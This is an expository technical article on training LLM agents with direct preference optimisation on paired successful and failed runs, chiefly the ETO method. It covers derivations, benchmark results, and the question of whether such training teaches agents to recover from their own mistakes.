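# Preference training of LLM agents on successful and failed trajectories, and whether it teaches self-correction

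## Agents, trajectories and the meanings of self-correction

A language agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts in an environment over several turns. Given a task in words, it issues a command to a website or a simulated house, reads the result, and issues the next command. Developers often improve such agents by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model on records of earlier attempts. Some methods pair a successful run with a failed run at the same task and adjust the model to favour the success, usually by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better run relative to the worse one. This training can help an agent complete more tasks without teaching it to notice and repair its own mistakes. The difference is easy to miss because researchers use "self-correction" for several abilities, and an agent can have one without the others.

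### A run, step by step

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) includes a short run from a simulated shop. The instruction asks for a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for under 40 dollars. The agent searches for those words and clicks a three-piece set at $15.99. In its written reasoning, the agent treats the set as already the right one, so it skips the options and clicks "buy now". The purchase scores 0.5 out of 1 because the agent never selected the 3pc option. A differently trained agent opens the same product page, selects the option, buys the item and scores 1.0.

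Write u for the instruction, a for an action and o for an observation. The failed run is then e = (u, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, a₃), and a run of n actions is e = (u, a₁, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁, aₙ). Such a record is a trajectory, or simply a run. The agent itself is a policy π, a rule that gives every possible next action a probability in light of everything so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole run:

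π(e | u) = π(a₁ | u) × π(a₂ | u, a₁, o₁) × … × π(aₙ | u, a₁, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)

Only the agent's actions appear as factors. The observations come from the environment and enter only as conditions. Most agents write a few sentences of reasoning before each command, and Song and colleagues count that text as part of the action. A remark such as "I picked the wrong item" therefore has a probability under the agent, and training can raise or lower that probability, as it can for a click.

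When the run ends, the environment returns a final reward r(u, e) between 0 and 1, where 1 means full success. The reward covers the whole run, so a score of 0.5 for the hair treatment does not show whether the search, the choice of product or the hasty purchase lowered it.

Much of the research uses three text environments. One is *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text version of a simulated home with six kinds of household task, such as heating an object and putting it in a given place. The agent types commands like "open" or "go to", reads "Nothing happens" when a command fails, and receives a final reward of 1 or 0.

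*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces the shopping site used in the run above, which has 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests. The agent receives a reward only when it makes a purchase, with partial credit for matching the requested attributes, options and price. "Success" means a reward of exactly 1.

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 elementary-school science tasks, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity, set in ten connected locations. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the agent reaches subgoals, so an agent can earn partial credit for an unfinished experiment.

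Because agents get partial credit, their average reward can be high even when their success rate is low. Suppose a WebShop request names two attributes, one option and a price limit. An agent that buys the right kind of product but misses only the option meets three of the four conditions, so it scores 0.75, but the run still counts as a failure.

### What clean expert runs leave out

Before any preference training, the usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given examples. On expert runs it also goes by the name of behavioural cloning. The experts can be people, stronger models or hand-written solvers. The trainer joins each run into one long text and minimises

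L = −[log π(a₁ | u) + log π(a₂ | u, a₁, o₁) + … + log π(aₙ | u, …, oₙ₋₁)]

averaged over the expert runs. The instruction and the observations stay in view but add nothing to the loss, so the agent learns to write the expert's actions and not the environment's replies.

The weakness of cloning an expert is that the data cover only situations the expert gets into. If the expert never picks up the wrong object, the data don't show what to do after picking it up. In the classic account, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), a learner that makes one mistake may then face observations quite unlike the expert's, which makes further mistakes likely. Suppose a task has H steps, each worth up to 1, and the cloned agent departs from the expert with probability ε at each step. It has H chances to go wrong, and each can lose up to H steps'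 worth of reward, so the expected loss can grow roughly as εH². With ε at 1%, the loss could be about 1 out of 10 on a ten-step task and 9 out of 30 on a thirty-step task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to get back on track, and proves that in the worst case even a learner that can query the expert during training does no better.

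Most household and shopping tasks are easier than the worst case, and in them the choice of training data matters. Shridhar and colleagues compared a cloned agent with one trained by DAgger, in which the expert supplies the right action for states the learner itself has reached. The cloned agent solved 10% of test tasks in familiar rooms and 9% in new ones, while the DAgger agent solved 19% and 22%. These were small models by present standards, and even the DAgger agent tended to repeat a failed command until time ran out. Adding a search procedure that proposed a different command after each failure raised its scores to 40% and 37%. A large part of its apparent resilience therefore came from the search procedure rather than from what the model had learned.

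LLM agents have the same problem, since many of them learn from the runs of stronger models and, as *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) points out, may meet states that those runs never visit. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) compared a student model's runs with those of a teacher, which was a copy of the student given written guidance for the task. At sampled points along the runs, 14–19% of the teacher's histories contained an uncorrected error, compared with 83–85% of the student's. A student that copies only the teacher therefore sees few uncorrected errors, although they will be common in its own runs.

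### Four things called self-correction

*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFWorld agent that should fetch an egg but picks up a tomato. An agent that picks up the egg on its first try shows prevention. Its run contains no error for the environment to signal or the model to find. Any error signal came earlier, in training, through the low rewards of failed runs.

Recovery means getting back to a successful course within the same run. In the example, the untrained model put the tomato in the microwave and never found the egg, while the trained one set the tomato aside and went for the egg. The environment only sometimes helps the agent notice a mistake. ALFWorld flags a command it cannot execute, but taking a tomato is a valid command, so the reply confirms it. The agent must itself compare that reply with the instruction to see the mismatch.

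On longer tasks, the first sign of an error can come very late. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated failed runs of agents that operate a desktop computer. In 78% of the errors, the problem became visible three or more steps after the action that caused it, with a median of 17 steps. Many agents keep only the latest screenshots in view, so the screenshots that show the mistake may be gone by the time its effects appear.

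Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, divide recovery into the onset of an error, its recognition and the recovery itself. One web agent selected the address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed an airport code into it at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and had the airline's page open again at step 8. Agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors in the collection, but in 172 of those recoveries the annotators could find no point of recognition. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason and then buy the right one, without any sign that it had recognised the loop.

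In revision, by contrast, the model sees its finished answer again and produces another. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, study the "intrinsic" form, in which the model receives no outside feedback. In one of their examples, the model calculates 192 modulo 7 as 1. After a standard prompt suggesting that there might be an error, it redoes the calculation and gets the correct remainder, 3. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the answer is wrong, because correct answers receive it too. Revision with feedback, such as the output of a failed software test, is easier, and results from one setting do not carry over to the other.

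In the remaining sense of self-correction, the agent fails at one task, draws a lesson, and applies it to a later one. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, distinguish learning that lasts only as long as the prompt from lasting changes to the model's weights. The environment's final reward usually shows that the earlier run failed, but the agent must still work out why and recognize, without being told, that the lesson applies to the new task. Duan and colleagues note that stored experience can also carry an old error forward. Preference training also changes the weights after failures, but the training procedure compares the runs, so the agent does not need to diagnose anything.

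### How a better score can hide unchanged recovery

Suppose that every run without a mistake succeeds, and that a run with a mistake succeeds only if the agent recovers. If m is the share of runs with a mistake and ρ is the recovery rate, the success rate is (1 − m) + mρ. In the invented figures below, the success rate rises from 60% to 70% in two different ways.

| Out of 100 runs | Before training | After, prevention only | After, recovery only |
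|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Mistake | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Mistake, then recovery | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Recovery rate | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Successful runs | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Success rate does not distinguish the two trained agents. Counting visible repairs would be worse, because the prevention-only agent makes 30 repairs, down from 40, and a reader of its runs might mistake this for a loss of repair skill. The separation between preventing and repairing errors also occurs in practice. Some of the agents that Gao and colleagues trained did better than others from a clean start, but about equally well when they had to continue from a history that already contained an error.

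### Measures

The recovery rate after a given mistake addresses this directly. The experimenter restores a run to the moment just after a known mistake, lets the agent continue, and counts how often it recovers. Choosing the mistake in advance matters because training changes which mistakes an agent makes, and those that remain may be harder to correct. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, but the evidence is slim because the strongest of the three models tested made only 30 errors and corrected 5.

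The resulting figure depends on what counts as recovery and where the mistakes come from. Undoing the local error is a weaker requirement than finishing the task. Hu and colleagues sample mistakes from failed runs, which excludes any mistake the agent repaired in a run that went on to succeed.

For revision, let A₁ and A₂ be the accuracy of the first and second attempts. The change in accuracy is Δ = A₂ − A₁. It mixes two rates: f, the share of wrong answers that the model makes right, and b, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. They combine as

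Δ = (1 − A₁)f − A₁b

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced this split, calling f the "critique score" and 1 − b the "confidence level". Kumar and colleagues report both kinds of change as shares of all problems, so their figures must be converted to get f and b. Their untrained model got 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems right at first and 41.4% after it was asked to check its work. Its answers went from wrong to right on 4.6% of all problems and from right to wrong on 15.8%. Dividing these by the shares of first answers that were wrong and right, respectively, shows that the model corrected about 10% of its wrong answers (f) and spoiled about 30% of its right ones (b).

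The same researchers then fine-tuned the model on synthetic repairs, each a wrong answer followed by a right one. Δ rose from −11.2 points to +1.8, but roughly 12 of those 13 points came from the model leaving right answers alone rather than correcting wrong ones. The rate b fell to about 7%, while f barely moved, to about 11%.

The two rates also determine how accuracy changes when a model revises its answer repeatedly. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that they stay constant from round to round, in which case accuracy approaches f/(f + b) whatever its starting value. For the untrained model above, that limit would be about 24%.

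### A working test for genuine correction

Li splits self-correction into detecting that an error exists, locating it, and producing a corrected solution. Given the figures on spoiled answers, a test of self-correction needs a fourth condition. The agent should detect the error, locate it, change the right thing, and leave correct work alone. In the hair-treatment run, an agent would pass if it noticed before paying that the order did not match the request, traced the mismatch to the unselected option, clicked that option, and kept the product it had rightly chosen. Starting the whole search again might also earn a reward of 1, but it would be much weaker evidence of self-correction.

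No single part of self-correction is enough. One of the models that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned never changed a right answer to a wrong one, or a wrong answer to a right one. In Li's experiments, Claude 3 Haiku, an older small model, flagged only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong but fixed 43 when told to check its work, so many of those fixes probably came from solving the problem afresh. The reverse is surface correction, where an agent states a diagnosis that has no effect on its action. Song and colleagues give the example of a ScienceWorld agent whose task is to find an animal. Its reasoning correctly states that a finger painting is not the target, but its next command selects the finger painting, and the run scores 0.

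An agent can detect an error without saying so. Duan and colleagues count a step aimed squarely at the error as recognition, even if the agent never mentions the error. The 172 recoveries without visible recognition are ambiguous, because an agent may have noticed the problem and left no trace of it. Repeating the run from the same point with the mistake removed would help settle such cases. If the agent still takes the same "corrective" step, the mistake did not prompt that step.

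## Training on pairs of whole successful and failed runs

*Trial and Error* (Song et al.) introduced Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), which pairs an agent's run at a task with an expert's run at the same task and trains the agent to favour whichever earned more reward. The two final rewards are enough to rank the pair, so nobody has to find the mistake in the failed run. Several later groups use ETO as a baseline, so results also exist for newer models.

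### From expert runs to preference pairs

ETO starts with behavioural cloning on expert runs. For WebShop, these were a few human demonstrations plus GPT-4 runs that scored above 0.7. For ScienceWorld, the commands came from a search procedure included with the environment. Where the expert runs contained no reasoning, GPT-4 wrote a rationale for each step.

The cloned agent then attempts every training task once (1,938 in WebShop, 1,483 in ScienceWorld and 3,321 in ALFWorld). For each task, the trainer compares the agent's reward with the expert's and labels the run with the higher reward e⁺ and the other e⁻. If the rewards are equal, the trainer drops the pair.

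"Success" and "failure" are therefore relative. An expert WebShop run that scored 0.8 is preferred to an agent's run that scored 0.5, though neither fully met the request. The agent's run is preferred if it outscored the expert's, but this is presumably rare.

DPO then trains the agent on these pairs for three passes through the data, at a tenth of the learning rate used for cloning. The trained agent becomes the starting point and reference model for the next round. It attempts the same tasks again, and its remaining failures are paired with the same expert runs. Song and colleagues used two rounds for WebShop and ScienceWorld and one for ALFWorld.

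Song and colleagues compare ETO to DAgger because both learn from situations the learner handles badly. A DAgger expert shows what to do in the states the learner reaches, but ETO's expert run starts from the beginning of the task and usually never passes through the state where the agent went wrong. The agent therefore gets evidence that its run was worse, but no example of what to do after making the mistake.

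### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from a standard goal in reinforcement learning: earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the reference model, and maximise

E[r(u, e)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the expectation over the runs that π produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(e | u) / π₀(e | u)] over those same runs. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π₀.

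An agent could pursue this goal by acting, collecting rewards and adjusting itself over and over. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. Define a new policy

π\*(e | u) = π₀(e | u) exp(r(u, e)/β) / Z(u)

where Z(u) is the sum of π₀(e | u) exp(r(u, e)/β) over all possible runs and makes the probabilities add up to 1. A little algebra turns the goal into

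β log Z(u) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The policy affects only the second term, which is largest when π = π\*. So the best policy's probability for each run is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. With β = 0.1, the factor for a run with reward 1 is e⁵, or about 148, times the factor for a run with reward 0.5.

Nobody can compute Z(u), because it sums over every run the agent might conceivably produce. It drops out, however, when two runs at the same task are compared. Solving the definition of π\* for the reward gives

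r(u, e) = β log[π\*(e | u) / π₀(e | u)] + β log Z(u)

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, sets the probability that e⁺ beats e⁻ at σ(r(u, e⁺) − r(u, e⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Both rewards contain the same term β log Z(u), so the subtraction removes it. What remains depends only on the two policies. Putting the policy in training, π, in the place of π\* and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss for one pair:

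L = −log σ(M)

M = β { log[π(e⁺ | u) / π₀(e⁺ | u)] − log[π(e⁻ | u) / π₀(e⁻ | u)] }

The margin M measures how much the trained agent has shifted towards the better run and away from the worse one, relative to the reference model.

This loss is less closely tied to the final reward in ETO than Song and colleagues suggest when they write that it directly maximises that reward. Bradley–Terry describes noisy judgements, so a run with reward 1 should be preferred to a run with reward 0.5 only about 62% of the time. ETO's trainer compares known rewards, so it always labels the better run as preferred, and a narrow difference in reward counts exactly as much as a wide one. The loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, without limit. Training therefore doesn't settle at π\*, and where it stops depends on the learning rate and the number of passes.

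### Only the agent's own tokens count

The probability of a run includes the probability of each reply from the environment. Those reply probabilities are the same under the trained agent and the reference model, so they cancel in both ratios. As in cloning, only the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the agent wrote contribute to the loss.

Most of those tokens are usually reasoning. In the failed hair-treatment run, several sentences of reasoning come before the words "buy now". The two runs in a pair can differ in wording as well as in the agent's decisions. Chen and Yuille (2026) point out in *Agentic-DPO* that DPO does not separate these differences, so the training can end up favouring a writing style.

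Researchers disagree about whether the derivation holds over several turns. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, object that the normalising term depends on the current state, and two runs soon reach different states, so their terms cannot cancel. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, instead derive the terms step by step. Each step contributes the value of the current state minus the expected value of the next. When these terms are summed along a run, they cancel in sequence and leave only the value of the starting state, which both runs share.

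The cancellation is exact only if the history fully determines the environment's next reply. Otherwise it leaves a remainder that grows with the randomness of the replies. Code interpreters usually meet the condition, as Xiong and colleagues note, and text simulators of shops and houses should come close. People and language models playing them do not meet it, so for an agent that talks to customers, the loss is an approximation even in theory.

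### One pair in numbers

Suppose β is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues and the value in ETO for WebShop and ScienceWorld. The log-probabilities below are invented.

| | Reference model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good run | −40 | −38 | +2 |
| Bad run | −35 | −45 | −10 |

Before training, the agent and the reference model are identical, so both changes are zero. The margin is also 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693. After training, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−10)) = 1.2. Since σ(1.2) is about 0.769, the loss falls to about 0.263.

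Under the reference model, the bad run is e⁵ times as likely as the good one. This does not affect the initial loss, which depends only on changes from the reference. By the end of training, the good run is about 1,100 times as likely as the bad one. The log of the ratio between them has changed by 12, and 10 of that comes from the drop in the bad run's log-probability.

The loss would be the same if the good run's log-probability had fallen to −42 and the bad run's to −49. The loss can therefore fall even as the good run becomes less likely. This drop in the good run's probability is called likelihood displacement.

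The update for each pair has a weight of σ(−M), which shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the agent still ranks wrongly have more influence on training. Here the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.23. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a summarising model without this weight or the reference model, some of its summaries ended up repeating one word over and over. A larger β makes the weight fall sooner. With β = 0.5, ETO's setting for ALFWorld, the same changes would give a margin of 6 and a loss of about 0.002, and the pair would have almost no further effect.

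The margin is a sum over actions, so an action that both runs share at the same point cancels out. The two hair-treatment runs open with the same reasoning and search, so if they formed a training pair, DPO would not train on that first step. The runs then differ in their reasoning, and from the third step in their commands too. From there on, DPO lowers the probability of every action in the losing run, whether or not the action did any harm.

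Longer runs add more terms to the sum, which can harm training. Shi and colleagues sorted failed ScienceWorld runs into three groups by length, with the same number of pairs in each. DPO produced worse agents as the failed runs got longer. Agents in these noisy runs tended to repeat actions or write meaningless words, which may have done as much damage as the length itself. Shi and colleagues' own loss, DMPO, which normalises for length and gives later steps less weight, worked better on the long runs.

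### Results on Llama-2-7B

Song and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023 that is far behind today's agents. The table shows average reward, multiplied by 100. "Unseen" tasks differ from the training tasks in some important way. For example, an agent trained to boil water might have to boil lead.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
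|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (cloning only) | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Best of 10 attempts | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Rejection sampling | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO scored highest on every test. It gained 12 points over cloning on unseen ScienceWorld tasks and 4 to 9 points elsewhere. Two other base models made similar gains on the same unseen tasks, with Llama-2-13B rising from 57.6 to 68.6 and Mistral-7B from 52.2 to 62.5.

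The largest gain, 12 points of average reward on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, is smaller when measured by success rate, which rose less than 5 points, from 73.5% to 78.2%. Much of the gain in reward must be partial credit. (The success rate is higher than the average reward because the environment counts some endings as successes even when the reward is below 1.) On WebShop the success rate rose from 33.0% to 37.5%, or 9 more tasks out of 200. On unseen ALFWorld tasks it rose 5.2 points, or 7 more tasks out of 134, few enough that chance could explain a good part of the gain.

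Rejection sampling is the most informative baseline. It adds the agent's own successful runs to the expert runs and repeats the supervised training, so the agent explores but doesn't learn from its failures. It made little difference on WebShop and slightly lowered the score on unseen ALFWorld tasks. Song and colleagues conclude that the contrast with failed runs is essential. The comparison supports them but doesn't isolate the effect of that contrast, because ETO also uses a different loss and, on two of the environments, a second round of exploration.

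With best-of-10 sampling, where the cloned agent gets ten attempts at each test task and only the highest reward counts, its score rose by only 0.7 points on WebShop and 4.6 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. The ETO agent scored higher with a single attempt, so its advantage probably doesn't come only from making the cloned agent's occasional good runs more frequent.

In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a form of online reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a reward and updates its policy, without expert runs for comparison. PPO scored far below cloning on ALFWorld, which Song and colleagues attribute to unstable training on all-or-nothing rewards. This result does not hold for online reinforcement learning in general. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) collects published figures from more recent online methods, including 93.7% on ALFWorld and 74.8% on WebShop with a model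 of only 1.5 billion parameters. The studies use different protocols, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much here. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), the longest-trained agents come close to the maximum score on ALFWorld, and the methods differ mainly in how quickly they reach that level.

### Reruns on other models

Three later groups trained ETO agents themselves. Shi and colleagues used Llama-2-7B again and filtered out noisy failed runs. Zhao, Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B in *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026). Chen and Yuille used three sizes of Qwen3.5 and other benchmarks. These included τ-bench retail, in which the agent handles requests from a simulated customer, and Mind2Web, which tests single steps on recorded websites.

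| Rerun | Model | Test | SFT | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | WebShop | 63.1 | 69.8 |
| | | ScienceWorld, seen | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| | | ScienceWorld, unseen | 56.0 | 61.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld, seen | 70.7 | 75.0 |
| | | ALFWorld, unseen | 83.6 | 86.6 |
| | | ScienceWorld, seen | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| | | ScienceWorld, unseen | 61.8 | 62.8 |
| Chen and Yuille | Qwen3.5-2B | τ-bench retail | 18.0 | 28.5 |
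| | Qwen3.5-4B | τ-bench retail | 20.4 | 32.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | τ-bench retail | 21.7 | 20.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | Mind2Web | 45.6 | 56.8 |

ETO usually helps, but by an unpredictable amount. When Shi and colleagues reran it on the same base model, the gain on unseen ScienceWorld tasks shrank from 12 points to 5. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was 1 point, and the score on seen tasks fell. Zhao and colleagues also tried DPO on HotpotQA, where an agent searches for facts and combines them to answer a question. The agent gave the exact answer 26.4% of the time after DPO, compared with 27.8% after cloning alone.

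The 9B model's results on τ-bench varied widely across three training seeds, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. Chen and Yuille attribute this spread to the high variance of training on whole runs. The simulated customer's randomness may also contribute, given the condition in Xiong and colleagues' derivation, but the two smaller models gained about 10 and 12 points on the same benchmark.

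Chen and Yuille's data also show that most of ETO's gain over ordinary cloning can sometimes be achieved without comparing successful and failed runs. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, the 2B model scored 57.1 after ordinary cloning and 85.3 after ETO, but it reached 83.4 after cloning the same expert runs in several alternative formats, with no failed runs. On τ-bench, the reformatted runs brought the same model only to 22.1, compared with 28.5 for ETO.

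### More rounds, single steps and no cloning

Song and colleagues varied three parts of the training method, the first of which was the number of rounds. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, scores rose for two rounds, and further rounds eventually lowered them. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second and third the agent did worse than the cloned agent it had started from. The headline results use the number of rounds that scored highest on each benchmark, which was two for WebShop and ScienceWorld and one for ALFWorld. If those numbers were chosen using the test tasks, the headline scores are slightly too high.

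Song and colleagues offer overfitting as the explanation. Every round uses the same tasks and expert runs, so the pairs provide less and less new information. The changing reference model may also contribute. ETO updates it each round, so the KL penalty limits how far the agent moves in one round but not how far it drifts overall. Xiong and colleagues show that updating the reference this way amounts to optimizing reward with no lasting penalty, whereas a fixed reference keeps the agent near its starting point. Repeating ETO's later rounds with a fixed reference would help separate the two explanations.

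Repeated rounds of preference training can improve a model when both runs in each pair come from recent versions of it. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, checking only the final answers, and raised its score on the MATH benchmark from 46.1% to 51.2%. But solving math problems with a code interpreter is a different kind of task from an ETO agent's, so this is weak evidence about how many rounds an ETO agent could go through before getting worse.

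The second variation compared single actions instead of whole runs. The trainer followed the expert's run up to some step, then let the agent choose the next action and finish the run. It used the final reward to decide whether the agent's action or the expert's was better. With the learning rate and β from the main WebShop experiment, the average reward fell to 8.3, less than half the untrained model's score. A learning rate ten times lower and a β of 0.5 raised it to 62.8, about the level of cloning. Mixing step pairs with whole-run pairs gave 64.3, below the 67.4 from whole-run pairs alone.

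Song and colleagues suspect that poor labels caused the result. The agent continues on its own after step t, and if it makes a mistake at step t + 3, the trainer marks a good action at step t as the worse one. The experiment is evidence against this crude way of judging actions, and later methods that compare steps or branches judge them differently.

In the third variation, the agent skipped cloning and learned only from pairs of its own runs. Llama-2-7B's WebShop score fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Rejection sampling from the same starting point raised it to 48.4, and ETO after that raised it to 51.2. Preference training seems to need an agent that already behaves sensibly some of the time. Chen and Yuille's method, which applies DPO to single actions, had 0% accuracy on both models they tested when they skipped initial cloning, because the agents drifted from the required format and the benchmark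 could not parse any of their actions.

### "Right from the beginning"

Song and colleagues list as a limitation ETO's assumption that "the agent generates wrong actions right from the beginning". They acknowledge that a real run may go wrong only at some intermediate step. The loss contains no information about which step that was. Zhao and colleagues examined one failed run in which the decisive errors came at turns 10 and 11. They argue that most turns in a failed run can be correct and that DPO may make those correct turns less likely too, which could lower overall performance.

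The assumption also matters for self-correction. Suppose the household agent that should fetch an egg picks up a tomato, notices the mistake, puts the tomato back, and then runs out of time before finding the egg. The run scores 0 and loses to the expert's run, so DPO lowers the probability of putting the tomato back as well as of picking it up. The expert never picks up a tomato, so nothing in the pair makes the correction more likely.

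Recovery could still improve as a side effect. If the agent had stood in front of the microwave repeating the same useless command, training would make that command less likely and other actions more likely, and one of those might be the repair. But the pair doesn't show which one. Song and colleagues suggest identifying the first bad action and collecting an expert continuation from that point, which would show the repair. They propose that GPT-4 could look for bad actions, since most environments do not flag them.

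The ETO experiments did not test recovery from mistakes. They measured average reward, success rate, and how quickly the score rises during a ScienceWorld run, and none of these tests starts from a known mistake. The ETO agent reached higher scores in fewer steps, as one would expect if it made fewer mistakes, but correcting mistakes faster would produce similar curves.

The two example runs from the trained agent suggest that training helps it avoid errors, since neither run contains an error for it to repair. In the shopping task, it selects the 3pc option before buying. In the ScienceWorld task, where the cloned agent had settled on a finger painting, the trained agent sees no animal in the living room, goes outside, finds a frog egg and takes it to the yellow box in the bedroom.

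The scores alone don't show whether the agent makes fewer mistakes or recovers from more of them. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, the failure rate fell from 32.8% to 27.6%, or by about a sixth. If every run without a mistake succeeds, this drop could come from a sixth fewer runs with mistakes and no change in the recovery rate. It could also come from a rise in the recovery rate from 50% to about 58%, with no change in the number of runs with mistakes.

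## Comparing whole runs, single steps or branches

Comparing whole runs can penalize all fifteen steps of a failed run even if only the ninth was a mistake. Working out which action caused the failure is called credit assignment.

With enough pairs, whole-run training can partly separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Opening the fridge appears in both successful and failed runs, so the increases and decreases in its probability largely cancel. Picking up the wrong object appears mostly in failed runs, so its probability keeps falling. Longer runs require more pairs, because each preference label covers more actions. Most remedies compare smaller pieces of a run, while others reweight the steps or don't use pairs.

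### Two actions at the same point

A step pair consists of two actions that follow the same history h. The DPO loss keeps its form, with one action in place of each run and h in place of the instruction. Because the history is shared, the preference applies only to the action that follows it. Labeling is now the hard part, because ranking the two actions requires estimating Q(h, a), the average final reward if the agent takes action a after history h and then carries on. Trainers usually estimate this with rollouts, in which they restore the situation, let an agent finish the run several times, and average the rewards.

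Labels based on only a few rollouts per action are poor. If one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%, five rollouts of each will rank the worse action higher about 17% of the time and tie about 20% of the time. ETO's step-level variant, which did no better than cloning, judged each action by a single continuation.

### Labels from tree search

*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) spreads its rollouts over a search tree. At each web page the agent proposes several actions, and a frozen copy of the base model, acting as critic, ranks them by how useful they look. The search picks an action by its average reward so far, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and the agent finishes the run. The final reward, 1 or 0, updates the average reward of every action on the path. The trainer combines this average with the critic's ranking to get Q, and makes a preference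 pair from two actions on the same page if their Q values differ by more than a threshold.

In the main test, Llama-3-70B tried to book restaurant tables on OpenTable, a live website. GPT-4V, a model that can read screenshots, judged whether each booking succeeded.

| Training | Success rate on OpenTable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| Cloning 600 of its own successful runs | 67.2% |
| Then DPO on whole runs | 71.8% |
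| Then DPO on step pairs, values from final rewards only | 75.2% |
| Then DPO on step pairs, values from rewards and critic | 81.7% |

All three DPO agents started from the model that scored 67.2%. Training on step pairs instead of whole runs added 3.4 points, and adding the critic gained another 6.5. Better credit assignment may not explain all of the 3.4 points, because tree search also visits pages that ordinary attempts miss.

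On WebShop, the step pairs added only 0.9 points to whole-run DPO. Putta and colleagues attribute this to WebShop's shorter runs, which average 6.8 steps against 13.9 on OpenTable, so that the final reward alone is enough. The WebShop agent's weakness after whole-run DPO was instead that it nearly always chose from the first page of search results and rarely clicked through to the next. Letting the original model use tree search at test time raised its success rate from 28.6% to 48.4%, a larger gain than any of the training produced.

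Tree search needs a way to undo actions. A simulator can restore an earlier state, but a payment made or an email sent on a live site may be irreversible, and the search is designed to try many actions, including wrong ones.

### A separate model that scores actions

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, also build step pairs by tree search but do not train the agent itself. They follow the best run in each tree and, at every step, pair its action with the lowest-valued alternative. DPO on these pairs trains a second, smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters. At test time the agent proposes five actions, and the small model picks the one whose probability DPO has raised most relative to the small model's reference model.

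With Phi-3-mini as the agent, the scorer raised average reward on WebShop from 0.30 to 0.61, compared with 0.53 for an agent trained with ETO. It also raised GPT-4-turbo's reward from 0.58 to 0.64, although the scorer's training data came from the much weaker Phi-3-mini. Using the scorer requires five proposals at every step instead of one.

The scorer can train on either type of pair, which allows an unusually clean comparison. The agent reached 0.61 with step pairs and 0.50 with whole-run pairs. The gap was similar with three proposals (0.50 against 0.42) and with seven (0.63 against 0.51). The test set had only 100 tasks, but step pairs did better at all three settings. These were short WebShop runs, where Agent Q found almost no difference between the two types. A scorer has to rank individual actions, so not knowing which actions led to success or failure probably harms it more than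 it harms an agent that only has to act well on average.

### Pairs from branches an expert abandoned

Rollouts are unnecessary if somebody has already explored the alternatives. ToolBench, a dataset of tasks that require calls to online services, contains search trees in which ChatGPT tried calls and sometimes abandoned one approach and went back to try another. Earlier training on ToolBench used only the successful path. In *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) follow that path and, at each branch, prefer the step that stayed on it to the step that left it. This gave them 69,393 pairs, of which they used 8,202.

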